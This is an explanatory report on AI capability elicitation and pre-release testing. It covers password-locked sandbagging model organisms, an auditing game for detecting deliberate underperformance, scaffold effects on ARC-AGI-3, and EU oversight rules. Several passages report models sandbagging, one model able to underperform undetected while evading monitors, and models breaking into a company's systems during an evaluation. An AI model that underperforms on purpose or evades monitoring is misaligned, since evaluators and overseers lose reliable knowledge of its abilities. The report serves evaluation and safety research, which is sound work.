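Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until about 2016, where people bred images. A small neural network drew each image from the coordinates of its points. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set with random changes. After some generations the user published a favourite, and others could breed from it. People discovered recognisable faces, insects and cars, although nobody had set out to produce them. One car was descended from images of a frog and, earlier, an eye and a face.

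Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the website for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), replacing the people with image-and-text models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. At first the models could publish at any point, which ended the session, but they published so quickly that the researchers fixed the session length.

The models tended to repeat themselves, filling their archives with dozens of nearly identical images, many shaped like foxes or fishbones. Earle and colleagues tried several ways to reduce this repetition and scored the results on four measures. The first measures how well the archive depicts 1,824 everyday things. The second measures how much the images vary in appearance, and the third how much their content varies, based on a model's captions. The fourth, which is not in the table, measures how evenly the images'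 family tree branches, and random choices scored highest on it.

| Who chose the images | Everyday things depicted | Variety of appearance | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The same, with a quarter of actions random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The same, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
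| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, Gemini produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but hardly more variety. Adding some random actions helped. More memory helped only up to a point. Gemini published many duplicates with no memory and considerably fewer when it remembered one step, but when it remembered ten steps, several runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above.

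The most effective change was to give each session a personality, drawn at random from 1,000 that another model had written. This brought the variety close to the human level, and slightly above it for captions. But 10 to 20% of the images in those archives were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect these work like adversarial attacks, images that cause a model to describe things that aren't there. If a model captions one meaningless pattern as a temple and the next as a nervous system, the two are scored as very different images.

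The search by Lu and colleagues is open to a similar error because it also uses a model to judge what is new. A task about quantum-inspired songwriting will differ from everything else in the archive whether or not it tests anything. The results with personalities support the advice from Lu and colleagues to use several scientists, but using too few may not help. With only ten personalities, the variety of appearance fell slightly, and one personality looking for "the dry red color of terracotta clay" produced a large set of almost identical reddish squares.

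The Picbreeder results may not apply to a scientist model, because inventing tests is very different from breeding pictures and the scientist model is explicitly told to look for something new. Better models may also explore better, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the Picbreeder experiment than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro because it fixated on perfecting a few images.

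## Experiments on whether testers draw out a model's full ability

An automated search records a failure whenever the model gives a wrong answer, even if another prompt or a little training would have produced the right one. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation would have shown. Researchers can't measure the whole gap in an ordinary model because they don't know the best score it could reach. So they hide a known ability in a model and check how much of it testers recover.

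### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A model trained this way on programming problems wrote good code when given the password and poor code otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

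*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a later study of the same kind, takes the gap to be the score with the password minus the score without it. The share that testers recover is then

(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, testers have recovered 75% of what was hidden.

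Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills behind a password, mostly in models with about 7 billion weights. The skills were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the skill. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code. The models improved quickly at explaining mistakes but never reached the level they had with the password.

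The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password, however many answers they trained on. This is a problem for developers who have no better examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which may have left some of Claude 3's ability undiscovered.

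Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

When testers have no good examples but can recognise a right answer, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's own successes. In one version, the researchers had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this up to 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever got a problem right. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 6% chance of getting even one right answer in 640, so most rounds would produce nothing to reward.

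### Comparing methods of recovery

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which had further training that disrupts the model's internal signals when the password is missing. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on a few examples and training a model to stop refusing requests both worked well on the password-locked models.

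Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got less clear-cut results. Their benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, generally with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
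|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small added part (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

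"Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the same open model, Mistral. The circuit-broken base model appeared to be guessing when given only worked examples, but it scored 60.8% when the researchers began its answer for it. Fine-tuning, the best method in 2024, did badly on the password-locked models, and its results varied widely from run to run. A likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used few examples, whereas fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions had needed hundreds in the earlier study.

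The last row is the researchers' own method, which adjusts only some of the model's attention heads, the small parts of the network that move information between tokens. They chose heads whose activity became less closely tied to that of related heads when the model was underperforming. This method was the most consistent, but on the password-locked models, five worked examples did about as well without any training.

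Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models prompted to do badly. Giving the models five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 6.5% on a school science test, far below what guessing would score. Such a low score is suspicious in itself, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A model that copied a weaker model's mistakes wouldn't stand out in this way.

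### The auditing game

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to detect when testers don't know whether a model is doing it. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), studied this with a game. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed without a password. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had 160 working hours to read answers, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours when it could also train them. The table gives the testers' estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

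| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Their confidence estimates may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence in each sandbagger to win, but the mistakes were real. After the first phase, they recommended only Cedar for release.

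Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that its makers had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. When asked how many musical instruments someone had, given a list that included five trombones, it counted the trombones as one and answered 8. With the password, it correctly answered 11. A small model could easily make the same mistake, so the wrong answer didn't look deliberate.

The honest models looked more suspicious than the ones hiding their ability. An AI agent reading the answers of Baobab, an honest model, flagged its score of 49.9% on a science test as possibly suspicious because it was so close to half. Prompts didn't help much either. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did. Probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly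 flagged Cedar. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the testers didn't trust them enough to use them as evidence.

Training on a single correct answer worked much better. It restored Cedar's full performance, and later analysis found that it would also have exposed Oak, but the testers ran out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges. They had trained Oak on other tasks, which did not change its hacking performance. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in earlier studies, did not raise any model's score. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it had worked earlier because the training data was closer to the tests.

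Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have hidden more ability than it did. Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges after training on one example, but by only 13 when given the password. The difference may be partly ability that ordinary prompts had missed and partly what the model learned from the example. Honest models also improved, and in noughts and crosses most of them reached nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. For these reasons, Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging is easier to remove than to prove, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task before measuring them.

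### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and researchers have usually trained it to be good at the task shortly before hiding the skill. Both facts probably make the skill easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in very small models, which needed two to four times as many examples to unlock when they had been locked from the beginning of training instead of afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that if a planted ability is trivial to recover, a method's success may show only that the lock was weak.

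In other ways, planted abilities are harder to find than natural ones. Cedar's makers set out to fool the testers, but usually no one is hiding an ability that nobody has noticed. A model that decided on its own to underperform might also have to write out its reasoning, which testers could read.

The range of models is narrow too. Both sandbaggers in the auditing game came from the same Llama model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 planted models, made in four ways from only three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Planted abilities are therefore better for rejecting elicitation methods than for approving them, since a method that recovers a planted skill may still miss skills that are hidden differently. When a method can't recover a skill that is known to be there, its failure to find a skill in a real model is little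 evidence that the model lacks it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it found no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models deliberately underperformed without explicit instructions. Researchers had constructed the situations to test for this, so the study shows that it can happen, but not that it happens in ordinary tests.

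### Gaps in ordinary models

Poor test conditions are a more common reason for low scores than sandbagging. With an ordinary model, researchers can compare a basic set-up with a better one, which gives a minimum for how far the basic set-up understates the model's ability. AISI did this with SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. New models in a minimal scaffold also did worse than the previous generation in the best scaffold, so a tester with basic tools could have concluded that a new model added no new capabilities. By 2025 the difference was shrinking, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark too easy.

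More computation during a test can also raise scores. A model can use it to work longer on one attempt, correcting mistakes as it goes, or to make several attempts. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation, according to figures Willison (2024) quotes. That is about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling. A year later, ARC Prize, the foundation behind these benchmarks, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task, while a scaffold from the company Poetiq scored 54% at $30 per task. The two systems used different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

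AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect more systematically. The researchers gave models different token budgets and recorded what the models could do with each.

| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million tokens | 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
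| Length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 |

The hours in the last row are the time a skilled person would need. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

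The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in hacking was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. But more computation didn't help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written.

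### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest published gap of this kind comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1% when *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March. The score depends on finishing the levels and on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

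In July, OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did on these games, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff examined the model's attempts and traced the problem to ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

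ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. On its standard scaffold, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other scaffold used OpenAI's own context management, which keeps private reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | With OpenAI's context management | Cost |
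|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each column. At the same level of effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 percentage points. On the standard scaffold, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the scaffold kept.

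This is arguably a hidden ability because the weights were the same and the better scaffold contained no information about the games. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and any developer can turn them on. Because these conditions are easily reachable, Astra had the ability all along by the definition used here, and the standard scaffold prevented the model from using it.

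TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for the other reading ("harness" is another word for scaffold). On this view, ARC Prize measured two different systems, and the 99.9% is the score of the model combined with the software that manages its memory. ARC Prize designed the standard scaffold to give every company's model the same minimal conditions, and deciding what to remember is part of the test. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold.

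Sol, a weaker model, reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although it was tested on the public games, so the settings alone can't explain Astra's result. Strands Agents, which makes scaffolds, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own, more elaborate scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the standard one. TNW reports that a scaffold from Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level. If these results hold up, an older model with an elaborate scaffold could match Astra, which used a simpler one.

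A scaffold can also supply part of the solution. According to the technology site Noqta, ARC Prize found that a scaffold designed around particular public games got Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet therefore rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and their cost.

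That distinction also makes sense for finding capabilities. Context management only lets a model use what it has worked out for itself, so Astra's higher score better measures what people can do with the model, while the lower score is better for comparing models. The ability was hidden from anyone who saw only the standard score, but not really from OpenAI, which had understood the problem since July.

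### Gaps in tasks with images

The models received each frame of the ARC-AGI-3 games as text rather than as an image, so neither score measures how well Astra interprets images. The planted abilities described above also involved only text. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, but it gives no result from a simpler scaffold for comparison.

Changes in prompting provide some evidence on images. For example, numbered marks helped GPT-4V locate objects. Tools that let a model crop and enlarge a picture could be tested in a similar way, by giving one model the same photographs with and without the tool. Half of the questions should be about tiny details and half about large, obvious objects. If the tool helped only with the details, the model could probably recognise them already but hadn't been able to see them clearly enough. If it helped equally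 with both, the cause might be the extra time spent on each picture, and testers would need to allow the model as many tokens without the tool as with it.

### When elicitation has gone far enough

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can do harder tasks when it gets more computation. If the model's results are still improving when the test stops, the score is only a lower limit on its ability. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed in that test.

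Results that level off are better evidence of a limit, but only for the method tested. On the standard scaffold, Astra gained 4.5 percentage points between high and extra-high effort and 3.4 between extra-high and maximum. If each further step had added about three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would have levelled off at about 73%. A tester who varied only the effort could reasonably have taken 73% for the model's limit, but a different way of handling memory raised the score to nearly 100%. So testers need to change several things, including the prompt, tools, memory and budget, before they treat a plateau as the model's limit.

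Testers also need to find out why a model failed. Mythos Preview didn't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers could start the model past the office network and see how far it gets.

When testers have a correct example, fine-tuning the model on it is a useful check. A large improvement means the prompts probably missed some of the model's ability, though the model may also have learned from the example. Open-ended research may have no correct example, and nobody could write one for abilities beyond those of any person.

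Testers can check their own skill by having colleagues hide an ability similar to the one they are looking for behind a password in a copy of the model. If the testers can't recover most of the hidden ability without the password, their failure to find the ability in the original model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, because abilities that nobody deliberately hid may be harder to bring out.

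How many tokens a test should use also depends on what users can afford. A skill that takes a billion tokens may be too expensive for most people today, but AISI expects budgets of that size to become more accessible as the price per token falls. A developer who stops at 50 million tokens because attackers couldn't pay for more will have to repeat the test once attackers can.

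## How capabilities are looked for before release

Since a developer can't test everything before a release, it starts by deciding which abilities would do serious harm if it missed them.

### Deciding what to look for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this association of AI developers usually look for capabilities before releasing a model. They begin with threat modelling, which means working out with specialists the steps by which someone could use a model to cause severe harm. Most of their tests concern hacking, AI research that a model carries out by itself, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

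For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

A danger that nobody imagined has no threshold and no test, so testers will find it only by accident or through open-ended prompting.

### From cheap tests to simulated attacks

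Developers can run automated benchmarks quickly, even during training, though an early version of a model may fail a benchmark only because the company hasn't fine-tuned it yet. The simplest use of benchmarks is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe, the developer may conclude that the new one is safe too. The Forum acknowledges that two models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow field that matters for some threat. Developers also can't use such a comparison to find an ability that none of the benchmarks measures.

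When a model is too strong for that argument, developers can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe attackers need but lack. For example, if novices usually fail at laboratory work, testers check whether the model can get them through a laboratory procedure. The conclusion will be wrong if the experts overlooked an easier route.

In a threat simulation, testers ask novices to carry out a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed. These studies are slow, and small ones provide only weak evidence. Suppose 9 of 20 people succeed with the model and 5 of 20 without it. If chance alone had decided which 14 of the 40 succeeded, at least 9 of them would have been in the group with the model about 16% of the time.

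In all these assessments, testers have to get the model to perform at its best. The Forum recommends asking the same thing in several wordings and distinguishing refusals from a lack of ability. Experts also probe the model by hand, which takes longer than an automated test but lets them explore complicated scenarios. They are most likely to notice an unplanned ability at this stage, because they can follow up on an odd answer. Automated search tools can suggest more tasks to try, but people still have to check the results.

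Outside testers often examine the model next. The company may then release it to a few users and monitor what happens. The Forum's report does not cover outside testing or monitoring, so actual releases are a better guide to those steps.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing a very low risk of misalignment. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning tendencies.

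Such a comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about the older model. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment from very low to low in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. METR researchers also tested the new models, and Anthropic reports that their findings agreed with its own.

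In that card, Anthropic names four hacking tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. They all concern weaknesses in software, so testers can run them with text and code alone. Images appear instead in the measures of general performance. Anthropic reports gains in "multimodal reasoning" for Claude Sonnet 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. None of these tests uses audio or video.

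A good score on MMMU-Pro indicates that a model can interpret diagrams, but not whether pictures bring out a dangerous ability that text alone would not. To find out, testers would have to run the same dangerous task with and without pictures. By contrast, OpenAI's red teamers held open-ended conversations with GPT-4o in speech and images in 2024, which is how the company noticed the model imitating voices.

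In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system of capability thresholds. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses. It blocked Astra from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a weakness, but plans to give trusted users more advanced functions later.

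OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools for customers, which took significant computing power. OpenAI had reason to worry because its tests had shown that, when pushed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The tests don't show that Astra does this without such pressure, but they make a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

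### Open-ended testing in the European Code of Practice

In the European Union, developers can commit to open-ended testing by signing a code of practice. One chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under Measure 3.2, signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The measure lists benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations only as examples of methods, so signatories can choose among them.

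The testing, though, is meant only to improve the developer's understanding of a systemic risk. The Code specifies four such risks: weapons of the kinds already mentioned, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider others, and the Code gives privacy as one example. The testing would cover an unexpected skill at working out where photographs were taken if the developer had identified privacy as a systemic risk for that model. The Code sets no minimum number of prompts or hours, so a company could satisfy the wording with a few afternoons of experimenting.

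Signatories to the Code must run evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". Modalities are kinds of data, such as text, images and audio, and signatories have some discretion over which ones to test. A company might test for help with biological weapons using only text, even though a photograph of a laboratory bench could let a model correct mistakes that a novice would never think to describe. But the Code lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of systemic risk, so a regulator would have grounds to ask why a company had left images out.

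The Code also sets standards for the quality of the tests. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it the tools it will have in use. They should have adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for whatever the tests may have failed to elicit.

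Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, with two exceptions. A company may go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That requires scores no higher than the earlier model's on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to arise and know of no change in the model that would materially increase the risk. These conditions are reasonable for a minor update, but they all depend on what the developer already knows. If a new model has an ability that no benchmark measures and nobody suspects, the company can meet every condition in good faith and skip the external evaluators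 who might have found it.

METR (2025) published a safety framework that draws on the Code and also provides for open-ended testing. An earlier version had separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and "integration of findings". The last step is easy to neglect, but a surprising result helps with the next model only if someone turns it into a test.

### Whom the Code binds

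The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The binding duties apply to companies that offer models with systemic risk in the EU. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations). Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

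The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law but can show that they do so in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The phrase about unexpected behaviours is therefore a commitment that only signatories have made.

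The Commission has been able to enforce the law on these companies since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

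The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Mondaq reports that some of the questions concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

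The AI Office has few people to do that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100, according to their statement in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), whose author was one of them. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, which would give the current unit between two and seven people per company. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years, leaving far fewer staff for each model. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office, but outside evaluators will still have to do much of the practical checking.

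### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators often have too little access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days, or four weeks, in the Code.

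Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards for "appropriate" access that they find in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data as well, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
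| AL3 | Everything, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative methods | A step-change in capability |

These differences in access affect what evaluators can find. Suppose a model gives one specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is from a single run. Only AL3 lets evaluators fine-tune the model. In the auditing game, fine-tuning exposed hidden abilities that prompts had failed to reveal.

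Evaluators can find a developer's blind spots more easily if they know about its own tests. Otherwise, they may spend a short visit repeating experiments the company has already done.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who learns how to get around the safeguards could leak the method, and one who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Helping evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with precautions already common in other industries.

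Some outside evaluators get longer access. One developer told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, that its longest period of continuous access for an outside evaluator was between three and five weeks, though this doesn't show how long access typically lasts. In the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the same developer says it turned off its safety filters for evaluators and gave them higher usage limits than customers, but still capped their use.

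### Less time and higher costs

By July 2026, some testers had days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Evaluators often share one connection to the model and soon reach its limit. Suppose four teams equally share a connection that allows a million tokens a minute, and each attempt at a hacking task uses 50 million tokens. In five days of non-stop testing, each team can make 36 attempts, or three at each of 12 tasks. If the model can do a task but succeeds in only one attempt out of 12 on average, there is a 77% chance that all three attempts fail and the team misses the ability.

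Harder tests also cost more to build. One AI company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy these for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers who then reported the flaws to the software's makers for repair would have to buy new ones for the next model.

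Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the visits are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who needs to be invited back may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result or ask for another month of testing. However, Axios gives no case in which an evaluator suppressed a finding.

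Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety evaluation. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do damage in training or internal tests, long before any customer uses it. Starting earlier would also give evaluators more time, but they would have to repeat much of the work on the final version.

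### What changes after release

More time for testing before release would not solve every problem. Goemans and colleagues argue that pre-release testing loses value as more of a model's ability comes from what people do with it after release. They cite an open version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when researchers gave it more computation and a new way of combining its answers. A developer that had tested the model without these additions would have underestimated it.

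Scaffolds also spread easily. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, but anyone with access to a suitable model can copy a good scaffold once it is published. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold for misuse around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Goemans and colleagues expect better models to make elaborate scaffolds even more useful, which would make it harder for developers to anticipate them all.

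One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can do, and many of the most impressive scaffolds use frontier models, so testing those models remains the best way to control the danger. Goemans and colleagues agree that such testing is still useful, but reply that cheaper methods let more people come close to the best possible performance, even if that performance doesn't change. A developer that tested only what a well-funded group could do in 2026 might therefore be right about the model's abilities and still underestimate how many people could soon use them.

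### Staged access, inside evaluators and repeated tests

Developers can respond by releasing a model gradually. The Code's examples include limiting access to vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights. If a company has missed a capability, it can then correct the mistake while few people have the model.

A small early release can miss rare behaviours, and its users may not represent later ones. Security companies given a model to check their code, for example, have little reason to give it holiday photographs. Staged access works best for a danger the developer has already found, as with Astra's hacking skills, because the developer then knows what to restrict. It helps less with unknown capabilities, though it limits the number of people who can discover them by accident at first.

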